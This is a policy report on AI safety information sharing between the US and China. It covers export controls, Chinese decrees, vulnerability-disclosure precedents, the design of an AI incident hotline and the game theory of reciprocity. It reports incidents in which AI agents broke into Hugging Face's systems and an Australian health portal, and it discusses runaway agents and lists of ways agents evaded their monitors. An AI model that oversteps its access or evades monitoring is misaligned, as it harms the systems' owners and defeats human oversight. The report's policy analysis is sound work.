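Under export law, an engineer who tells a foreign company how to build a controlled item has exported technology, even if nothing is shipped. The main exception is for information that anyone can obtain, and another covers work on public standards. If the company is on the Entity List, as Zhipu is, the engineer usually needs a licence even for technology they could send almost anywhere else without one.

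Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) reports that the Defense Department added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies" in June 2026. That list mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchases, so an American developer does not need a licence merely to talk to Alibaba. China restricted 56 American entities two weeks later, probably in response.

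The department also updated a list of foreign research institutions in July. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, replied that Washington was politicising and weaponising scientific cooperation. A listing can discourage contact without forbidding it, as the IEEE's treatment of Huawei's reviewers showed in 2019.

The chip rule of November 2026 covers computing power, so it has little effect on messages. It would matter if an American and a Chinese company wanted to test a model together on rented computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that selling computing power was not an export, since the customer received no goods, software or technology. The new rule departs from that advice for large amounts of computing power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

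A data centre now has to know who owns its customers. If it cannot or will not say, the chip supplier has to treat this as a warning sign, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later sells enough of their capacity to Chinese companies. A short joint test would probably stay well below the rule's limit, but the partners would have to find a data centre willing to do the paperwork.

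The rule loosened the law in one respect by cancelling the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had created the separate control on the weights of certain closed models. That control has presumably gone too. Zhipu would still need a licence to receive unpublished weights from an American developer, because it is on the Entity List.

China's commerce ministry called the restrictions on remote computing an attempt to suppress China's AI development and interfere with its cooperation with other countries, as quoted in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. The US government says it is only closing a loophole in existing controls. The two accounts largely describe the same policy, since the existing controls were also meant to limit what Chinese developers could do with American chips.

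### The Chinese decrees

Chinese law has become a comparable obstacle. On 30 November 2026 three US government bodies warned companies about six decrees that China's State Council had issued since April. Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026) reprints the US government's summary. Beijing is not known to have applied any of the decrees to an exchange about AI safety, so the effects in the last column are inferences from the powers the decrees give.

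| Decree | Subject | Possible effect on a safety exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 834 | Security of supply chains | An American company that investigates a Chinese supplier after a fault could face penalties |
| 835 | Foreign laws that China considers improper | A company that refuses to deal with a Chinese partner because of US law could face penalties or a lawsuit |
| 837 | Investment abroad, and transfers of technology and data | A Chinese developer might need approval to send technical detail |
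| 839 | Critical minerals | Little or none |
| 841 | Entry to and exit from China | A Chinese engineer who broke the rules on technology exports could be unable to leave the country |
| 842 | Protection of chip designs | Little or none |

Decree 837 bears most directly on what a Chinese developer may send. It restricts transfers of technology, data and technical staff, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026) confirms that China's new outbound investment rules also set requirements for exporting technology, services and data.

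Since September 2026, Decree 841 has allowed the authorities to stop individual Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break the rules on technology exports in a way that may endanger national security in industry or technology. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) predicts that this will make Chinese companies more cautious and slower in dealings covered by these rules. An engineer who might lose the right to travel has a strong reason not to answer a foreign colleague's technical question, even if the answer would probably be legal.

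Decree 835 concerns American companies more. So far China has used it only against two EU investigations into Chinese companies, in May and August 2026. But a Shanghai court had already ruled under an older law that a Singaporean shipping company could not use foreign sanctions to justify refusing to deliver goods, even though Singaporean law governed the contract. An American developer with business in China might find it hard to leave a binding information-sharing contract if Washington blacklisted its partner. A voluntary arrangement that either side could end at any time would be safer.

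In August 2026 China banned all organisations and individuals in the country from cooperating with seven American entities, including an NGO, that work on advanced technology. A Chinese developer therefore cannot lawfully run a joint safety project with any of them, even on a harmless subject.

The two governments describe the decrees differently. The US government said in its advisory that "all U.S. companies with business-related interests in China should be concerned", according to ABC News' *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China* (2026). MOFCOM answered that the rules are defensive, target no particular country and pose no problem for companies that obey the law, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). The ministry cited a survey in which 92% of American companies said their Chinese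 operations were profitable.

Part of the Chinese defence is sound. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds that decrees 834 and 835 mostly organise and strengthen tools that China has built since 2020. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) describes those tools as a response to foreign sanctions and export controls. The survey gives the defence less support, because a company can earn money in China without discussing its technology with a competitor there. The claim that law-abiding companies have nothing to fear fails if American law requires a company to refuse a request and Chinese law punishes the refusal.

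The advisory contains no specific instructions for companies, as the Bloomberg reporter Eric Martin noted. But a careful legal department will probably still read it as a reason to avoid optional contact with Chinese companies, and warning a competitor about a safety problem is usually optional.

### Three cases from cybersecurity

Security companies have exchanged confidential warnings across borders for decades. Their experience offers some evidence of what happens when one company's government can demand the information, or when a government interferes in some other way.

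Since September 2021, companies that make or sell network products in China have had to report security flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. The rules also forbid anyone to share details of an unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation or person, except the product's maker. Fixing a flaw usually takes much longer than two days, so the ministry learns of many flaws while they can still be used for attacks. In 2023, researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported that the ministry shared this information with organisations with ties to Chinese intelligence.

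An early case involved a flaw in Log4j, free software that much of the internet relies on. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. Cooperation is meant to produce such warnings, and this one helped defenders in many countries. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. A Chinese company can therefore warn an American organisation, but it has good reason to tell its own government at least as quickly.

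Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies details of flaws in its products shortly before it releases the fixes, so that they can protect their customers. In July 2025, hackers attacked organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software at about the time the programme's members were learning of those flaws. Microsoft linked some of the hackers to China. It investigated whether a member had leaked the details, but nobody has publicly proved that one did.

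In August 2025 Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members now get only a general written description, when the patch is released. They can still protect their customers, but they start later and with less information. Microsoft did not have to decide whether any particular Chinese company was honest, because even an honest one would have to report flaws within 48 hours.

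In the third case, FIRST, an international forum of teams that respond to computer security incidents, suspended Huawei in September 2019 because it was on the US Entity List, not because of a leak. Huawei's equipment was still running in networks around the world, and the people who would have to fix it lost access to private warnings that might have concerned it. The suspension made Huawei's customers less safe and did not stop Huawei from doing anything dangerous.

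China's reporting rule makes it unwise for AI developers to send a Chinese company details of an unfixed flaw. They should also expect that Washington can break up a working exchange even if no member has misused it, as the Huawei suspension shows.

The 48-hour rule may not cover jailbreaks, since it was written for flaws in network products. It very probably covers ordinary software flaws in the tools that let an AI agent use a computer. Unlike software flaws, jailbreaks often have no complete repair, so waiting for one, as Microsoft does, might mean waiting indefinitely. A developer could send a general description once it had blocked the attack on its own service, but the recipient might still be exposed when its government read the message.

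### Can Washington demand the information too?

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American company must hand over data in its control in answer to a valid warrant, even if it stores the data abroad. The FBI can also demand certain customer records through a national security letter and forbid the company to disclose the demand. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

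American companies also pass on information voluntarily. In 2013 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft told US intelligence agencies about flaws in its products before it released fixes. Microsoft said this gave the government a head start on protecting itself, which is plausible, but an agency that knows of an unfixed flaw can also use it to spy. The National Security Agency used a flaw in Windows for years without telling Microsoft. After someone stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, North Korean hackers used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

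A Chinese developer would therefore be sensible to ask an American partner the questions Microsoft asked about China. The answers differ somewhat, because the United States has no general rule that companies must report every unrepaired flaw to the federal government. American companies can also fight government demands in court, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an iPhone. A Chinese company would find it much harder to resist its government in public.

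Mandatory reporting is not always a reason to distrust a partner. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to report flaws to the authorities within 24 hours, but only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. These reports can help a government stop an attack in progress, and they give it little information that the attackers do not already have. The Chinese rule is more worrying because it also covers flaws that no attacker has found.

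Before sending anything, a developer in either country could ask whether the message would still do more good than harm if the other government read it the same day. By this test, the developer could usually send a notice that an attack is under way, but not a working method of attack.

### What a company could send today

The law in both countries and the security industry's experience suggest dividing information into three classes. Companies would need legal advice on particular cases, especially if the recipient is on a sanctions list.

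| Class | Examples | From an American company | From a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public findings | A published test result, incident report or safety framework | No export licence needed | Generally allowed once published, but details of a software flaw normally have to wait for the repair |
| Defensive warnings | Notice of an attack on the recipient, or of a flaw in its product | Usually allowed, but technical detail for a company on the Entity List may need a licence | Allowed to the maker of a faulty product, but not to other foreign companies before the flaw is public |
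| Restricted technical detail | Attack code, methods for eliciting dangerous abilities, unpublished weights | Licence normally needed for a company on the Entity List; for others it depends on the item and its use | May need official approval, with personal risk for staff who get it wrong |

Public findings are the easiest to share because the sender does not have to trust anyone. If Anthropic publishes a study of how its model behaves under attack, Zhipu can read it like everyone else. An Anthropic engineer who answers Zhipu's follow-up questions in private has to be more careful, because the answers might reveal more than the company published. The engineer could avoid this problem by publishing the answers too.

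A defensive warning has to reach a particular company quickly. Suppose an American developer's agents attacked a Chinese company's servers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The developer could tell the company when the attack began, which addresses it came from, what the agents had reached and how to shut them out. The Chinese company could act on this without learning how the agents worked or how they had escaped control. Such facts probably do not count as controlled technology.

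A warning about a software flaw needs slightly more detail. Since 2022 the American controls on hacking tools have had exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to cyber incidents. Those exceptions alone do not override the Entity List, so a warning to Zhipu should contain only what Zhipu needs to protect itself. If the flaw is in Zhipu's own product, Zhipu may have to tell the Chinese ministry within 48 hours, so the sender should check whether its own systems use the same faulty code before sending the warning.

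Companies can send each other safety warnings without new treaties, but they need to know whom to contact. Each large developer could publish an address for these warnings and promise to read messages from any country. Most big software companies already do this for security flaws.

Companies should be most reluctant to share the third class, even when the law would allow it. An American developer might be free to send certain jailbreaks to an unlisted Chinese company without a licence, but it could not control who used them next. If its testers found that a Chinese model would help someone make a biological weapon, they could tell the model's developer which safeguard had failed and on what kind of request. They could leave out the exact prompts and the model's answers, and ask their government to decide whether to pass those on.

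## How would a US–China AI incident channel work?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but the channel did not appear to be open by early December. They have not published a definition of an incident, a deadline, or the name of an office on either side. Earlier hotlines suggest that this one would work best if permanent staff used it routinely to exchange short written notices. Both governments would also need their own companies to report incidents to them first, and American law does little to ensure that.

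### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first talks devoted to AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement, and there is no public record of a second round.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't require either government to change any known practice, and neither could verify the other's compliance. But it showed that they could agree on a narrow point about AI while still arguing about chips.

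Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident channel to Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. He suggested that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip export controls were not part of the discussion. Chinese officials did not say that day whether they accepted. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue, held within the two countries' trade consultations, according to National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

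Trump and Xi approved the channel at the White House on 25 September. The two governments published almost the same text, the Americans in a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese through the State Council a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

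| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The difference in terms matters little as long as Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Under a written protocol, though, an official who did not want to report an accident could argue that the system involved was not superintelligent.

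The White House presented the channel as a way to keep serious incidents from escalating, but did not say when it would start or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

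In his speech of 10 November, Bessent added that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The country where the model came from would therefore have the duty to warn, and it usually knows most about the model. But the country under attack may notice the incident first.

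Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese account set no limits on military systems. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but did not explain them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). None of these statements included an opening date for the channel.

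### Did the November exchange take place?

United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the US and China had confirmed 27 November as the date for their AI dialogue and were preparing the agenda online and in person. On 24 November Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on the 27th, so the meeting remains unconfirmed.

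Washington could also count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, since the leaders discussed AI there and Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times, had expected the summit to advance the dialogue. The later date suggests that officials thought they still had technical work to do.

The two militaries seem to be further along. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), they were also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but slowly, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. These contacts could help if an AI system caused trouble for a ship or an aircraft, but they would not help much with an AI agent inside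 a hospital's computers.

The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, which is a weakness. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If it collapses, either government could suspend the consultations, and the channel might be suspended too unless it had its own staff and agreement by then.

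### Which events should trigger a notice?

Analysts have suggested defining an incident by the event, the harm or the cause. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told the American state broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

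Each definition has a drawback. Duty officers could recognise Triolo's trigger quickly, but it would cover many harmless intrusions. Chan's would exclude those, but a government that waited for serious harm would send its warning too late to prevent it. Sisson's distinction matters most to the receiver, but the cause may be unknown in the first hours.

The two governments could combine them by using Triolo's event as the trigger, Chan's harm to decide how urgent it is, and Sisson's cause as something to report once investigators know it. Sisson also said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both leaders. One possible scheme would look like this:

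| Level | Example | First notice | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | An agent entered an ordinary website in the other country, and its developer has stopped it | Within three days | Duty staff |
| Serious | An agent reached a hospital, a power company or a government system, or is still running | Within six hours | Duty staff and senior officials |
| Critical | Nuclear command or something equally important may be affected | At once | Both leaders |

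The routine level would give the staff something to do between emergencies. It would also build up a record of cases, which the Chinese side seems to want. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that nobody can collect cases without notices, or learn how the risks develop without cases.

That post, which 华尔街见闻 republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations and is probably the best public guide to Beijing's aims. It proposes that the two countries first agree on how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how soon, what to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. It also proposes giving other countries a voice, which Washington is unlikely to accept in a bilateral channel.

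Some AI dangers don't involve an intrusion. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested protocols for two dangers: agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. A thief who copied a model with such capabilities would not have entered any computer in the other country. The governments would need a separate trigger for this, perhaps the theft of a model that had failed a test for dangerous capabilities. They would find this trigger harder to agree on, because giving notice would reveal to a rival that the model existed and that someone had stolen it.

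### Who should send it, and how soon?

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks the channel's value depends on how the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". Bessent and He lead the talks, but neither the US Treasury nor a vice premier's office is a natural place to receive technical warnings overnight.

Triolo expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, who could be based in existing AI safety bodies or in new regulators. On the American side, CAISI understands models but was not set up as an emergency service. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has more experience of responding to attacks, and the State Department has run a 24-hour centre for messages about nuclear weapons since 1988. China's internet regulator oversees a national computer emergency team, CNCERT, that could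 do the same job. CnAISDA could supply experts, but it had no staff of its own when it launched.

A case from 1995 shows why it matters who receives a notice. Norway told Russia's foreign ministry in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the message did not reach the crews who watched Russia's early-warning radars. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin before it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. A notice about an AI incident sent to a trade ministry could fail in the same way if it did not reach the people defending a power grid.

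The deadline should run from when a government has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, even if it does not yet know the cause. Otherwise officials could delay reporting by continuing to investigate. The first message would contain little, and the sender would correct it later. If the agents were still running, updates every few hours would make sense.

Each government also needs to be able to ask questions through the channel. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The victim might see the intrusion days before the agents' developer did. In that case, Beijing should be able to ask Washington whether an American company was responsible and expect at least an acknowledgement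 within hours.

### What a notice could contain

The United States, China and Russia already accept a similar duty to report nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which Swedish monitors detected before Moscow announced it, governments wrote a convention on early notification. A state must notify others of an accident that could spread significant radiation across borders. It must give the time, place and known or suspected cause, but it does not have to explain how its reactors work.

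A notice about an AI incident could follow the same approach:

- when the incident began, and whether it is continuing
- which systems in the other country it has reached or may reach
- the internet addresses or accounts that defenders should block
- whether the sender's government ordered the activity
- what the developer has done to stop it
- how confident the sender is in each statement, and when the next message will come

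None of this requires the sender to describe the model, its safeguards or how they failed. The notice would leave out unrepaired software flaws for the same reason that companies hesitate to tell rivals about them.

The receiver also has to know the message is real. A telephone call is poor proof, because AI can now imitate an official's voice. The two governments could instead use digital signatures. The sender signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature with a matching key that the sender handed over in advance. If someone forges the message or changes a word, the check fails. Washington and Moscow solved the same problem in 1963 by delivering the coding tapes for their hotline through their embassies.

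A signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. The channel's equipment should run separately from the networks that an incident might disable. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, has a project called CATALINK that aims to build a resilient global communications system to keep conflicts from starting or escalating.

The two sides would also have to settle what the receiver may do with a notice. The receiver would need to pass the addresses and accounts to the people defending its networks. The two sides could agree not to publish a notice without the sender's consent, or at least not until the sender had stopped the agents. They could also agree not to use it in court or as grounds for sanctions. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts will depend on how both sides protect sensitive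 information.

Nobody can enforce a promise not to show a message to the intelligence services, so the sender should write it assuming they will read it. The same applies to warnings between companies.

### Companies have to report at home first

Triolo argues that both governments need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they can agree on a threshold for telling each other. Existing rules differ a good deal in what they cover and how fast a company must act:

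| Rules | What a company must report | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | More serious incidents that damage networks or data | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most other operators |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
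| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |

China has by far the shortest reporting deadlines, but its rules deal with damage to networks rather than the behaviour of AI models, and they were written for the operator of the damaged system. If a Chinese developer's AI agent broke into a computer in Ohio and left the developer's own network unharmed, the developer might not have to report it to the Chinese authorities.

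The EU's system fits AI incidents better. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines in days. But the reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, and neither is part of the US–China channel.

California's definition is narrow. For example, it covers a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. The state's emergency office may, but need not, send the reports it receives to the federal government, and there is no general federal duty to report such incidents. OpenAI could therefore have to report an event to the EU within five days, while the federal government would learn of it only if the company or California chose to share it.

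Yuyuan Tantian quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, as saying that his state could try out cooperation with China before the slower federal government does. California could share its experience of collecting reports, but it would be poorly placed to run the channel itself, since a state official can't tell Beijing whether an American intelligence agency was behind an intrusion.

A short US federal rule could require frontier developers to tell one national office within 24 hours when they have good reason to believe that their model has acted outside their control on someone else's systems. China could add the same event to its existing rules and keep its shorter deadline. Neither country would have to adopt the other's definition of safety, which would be the hardest part of a wider agreement.

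### Two incidents from 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage that month. OpenAI published the full report on 26 August.

The attack involved two American companies, so a strict cross-border rule would not have required a notice. Triolo's trigger, taken literally, would have required one because it covers intrusions in either country. A sensible rule would probably fall between the two. Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face, so Beijing had reason to ask whether anyone had tampered with them.

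| Date | What people knew | What Washington could have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Perhaps nothing outside the companies | Nothing |
| 16 July | Someone had attacked Hugging Face | The US government did not order it. The cause is unknown, and Chinese developers should check their accounts and files |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | An American company's agents did it without instructions from the government, and the company is containing them |
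| 26 August | Most of the facts | A final notice referring to the published report |

The notice of 20 July would have been the most valuable, because it would have contained something Beijing could not read in the news. It could not have been sent until nine days after the attack began. If the reporting rules had applied and the clock had started on 20 July, New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the EU Code's on 25 July and California's on 4 August. A 24-hour deadline would have been better than any of these, but no reporting rule could have shortened the nine days, because that requires developers to detect such incidents sooner.

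The notice of 16 July would have been more awkward to answer, because Washington would have had to ask its own agencies whether they were involved before denying involvement. A hasty denial that proved wrong would have badly damaged the channel, so it would have been safer to say only that the government was investigating and had so far found no official involvement.

In the Australian Medicare case, an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for health data. The case meets almost any definition of an incident because the agent crossed a border into a foreign government's system, but the US–China channel would have had no role. Australia disclosed the breach publicly and, as an American ally, has many other ways to reach Washington.

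If the portal had belonged to China's health service, Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion from American computers into a government database, which looks the same as espionage. Under the scheme above, the American government would have had to send the first notice within six hours of learning that the agent came from OpenAI. If China had noticed the intrusion first, it could have asked Washington, which could have checked with the few companies able to run such agents. Washington could then have named the company, the dates of access and the accounts to close, and confirmed whether the company still held any of the data.

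Chinese officials might not have believed it, but they could have compared it with their own logs, and a named company would have confirmed its part.

### Hotlines that people used, and some they did not

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following year the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link. They chose this over a telephone because written messages gave the leaders time to think and translators less chance to make mistakes. Operators tested the link every hour.

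The Washington–Moscow hotline first proved useful in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and told Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. An AI notice would likewise explain an alarming event before the other side drew its own conclusions.

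The US and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 because their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other, sometimes to the point of collision. The two navies agreed on rules and signals, exchanged information about incidents through their attachés, and met regularly to review them. Most participants in these meetings were naval officers, who understood the manoeuvres and had a professional interest in avoiding collisions. American and Chinese AI engineers might find it similarly easy to discuss a runaway agent.

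The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, come closest to what an AI channel needs. Their staff have exchanged thousands of notices in fixed formats, nearly all routine and mostly about missile launches and other matters covered by treaties. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the same link for serious cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. When Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, it stopped sending most of the notices the treaty required but said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches under an older agreement.

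The American record with China is worse. On 25 September 2015, exactly eleven years before the AI agreement, Obama and Xi announced a hotline on cybercrime. It was meant to let each side complain if the other responded poorly to its requests for help with an investigation. There is little public evidence that it ever mattered in a crisis, and the dialogue that supported it lapsed after 2017.

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day. The equipment was in place, but someone senior had to agree to take the call, and the Chinese side declined. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

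| Line | Regular traffic | Who had to agree before it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | Hourly tests | Nobody, since operators were always on duty |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Incident reports and regular meetings | Naval officers |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1988 | Frequent notices in fixed formats | Nobody, for most notices |
| US–China cyber hotline, 2015 | Little known | Senior officials |
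| US–China defence calls, 2023 | Occasional | The defence minister |

The crisis lines that people used had regular traffic and staff who could accept a message without political approval. Washington and Moscow also badly wanted their line to work after coming close to nuclear war, whereas Chinese officials have often treated military contact as something a rival has to earn. Some Chinese strategists argue that crisis lines encourage the United States to take risks near China's coast, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver.

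That argument applies less to AI accidents, because both countries build agents that could escape control and neither gains from an accident of its own. But an AI channel could still go silent during a dispute over Taiwan or chips. The best protection is a line that delivers written messages without the receiver's agreement. When China refused to talk to Austin in 2023, such a line would at least have let him send it a message.

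Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for IST, that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking. Weekly test messages would be an easy way to start. The two sides could also rehearse an invented incident twice a year and compare how long each step took.

### False alarms, cover stories and blame

One objection is that the channel will produce false alarms. A developer may blame its own agents for an attack that someone else carried out, or a government may send so many minor notices that the other side stops reading them. The nuclear centres show that staff can handle many routine messages if the format marks the urgent ones. Mistaken warnings are harder to deal with, since a hospital that disconnects its computers because of one can harm its patients. Senders would have to state how confident they are and promptly withdraw any notice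 that proved wrong.

Deniable attacks are a more serious problem. A government could break into a rival's network on purpose and then send a notice blaming a runaway agent. A simple calculation can show how the channel's usefulness depends on how often this happens.

Suppose Beijing finds an intrusion and thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington ordered it. It believes that Washington would send a notice after 90% of accidents, and would send a false one after 20% of deliberate attacks. If a notice arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate is

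0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9%.

If Beijing thinks Washington would send a false notice after 90% of its attacks, the chance stays at 30% and Beijing learns nothing from the notice. So the channel is worth having only if lies on it are fairly rare or fairly easy to detect. It helps if a notice includes details the receiver can check against its own logs and names a company whose staff, customers and regulators might contradict a false story. Beyond that, the two sides' honesty would depend on their incentives.

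A less obvious danger is that silence looks more suspicious as the channel becomes more reliable. With the same numbers, if no notice arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack rises to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 77%. But an American company might not yet have noticed what its agents were doing, as OpenAI apparently had not for several days in July. Both governments should therefore agree that the absence of a notice proves nothing until the other side has had time to answer a direct question.

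Officials may also worry that sending a notice admits fault. The agreement could state that sending a notice does not mean accepting legal responsibility and that neither side will use it as evidence in a claim for damages. Governments can also distance themselves from their companies, as Bessent did when he held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack. This would be less convincing from Beijing if the developer were state-owned, or from Washington if the agents were working on a Pentagon contract.

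Legal language will not remove the embarrassment or protect the company, which may face lawsuits and investigations at home once its government knows. A developer that reports quickly could receive some leniency. Without that, its lawyers will advise it to be very sure before reporting anything, and the first notice will arrive late.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, told a panel after the September summit that its limited results may be close to the most the US–China relationship can support. Even if he is right, most of the design above would still be possible. The channel needs a few dozen staff, an agreed form and a secure line, and neither country would have to slow its AI development or give up any chips.

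## What makes reciprocal sharing hold?

Neither Washington nor Beijing can force the other to send a warning or publish an honest test result, so each will keep sharing only while it expects to do better by sharing than by withholding. Some safety information is worth sharing even if the other side sends nothing back. Other kinds need reciprocity, which lasts if the two sides expect to deal with each other for a long time and can usually tell when the other is withholding. They can already detect withholding in a few areas, such as tests of open-weight models, but not in most.

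### When a government needs something in return

Suppose an American AI agent escapes control and gets into a Chinese hospital's computers. Washington would want Beijing to know this was not an attack, even if Beijing had never sent a warning of its own. Sharing can serve the leader's own interest, as it did with the nuclear locks, and Bucknall and colleagues count this as a separate motive for cooperation.

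Common testing rules, by contrast, pose what game theorists call an assurance problem. If both sides run the same public tests with the same limits and publish every attempt, they can compare their results. If only one does, its effort is wasted. Neither gains by holding back while the other goes ahead, since the tests contain no secrets, but each wants to know that the other will start.

If each side keeps a list of the ways its own agents have evaded their monitors, each could use the other's list to improve its monitors. But sending its own list would show the rival's hackers where its companies are weak. Each side would therefore most like to receive a list and send nothing, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

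Some made-up payoffs for one side show the difference:

| What is shared | Both share | Only the other side shares | Only this side shares | Neither shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about one's own runaway agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Public test results in a common format | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lists of ways that agents evaded monitors | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

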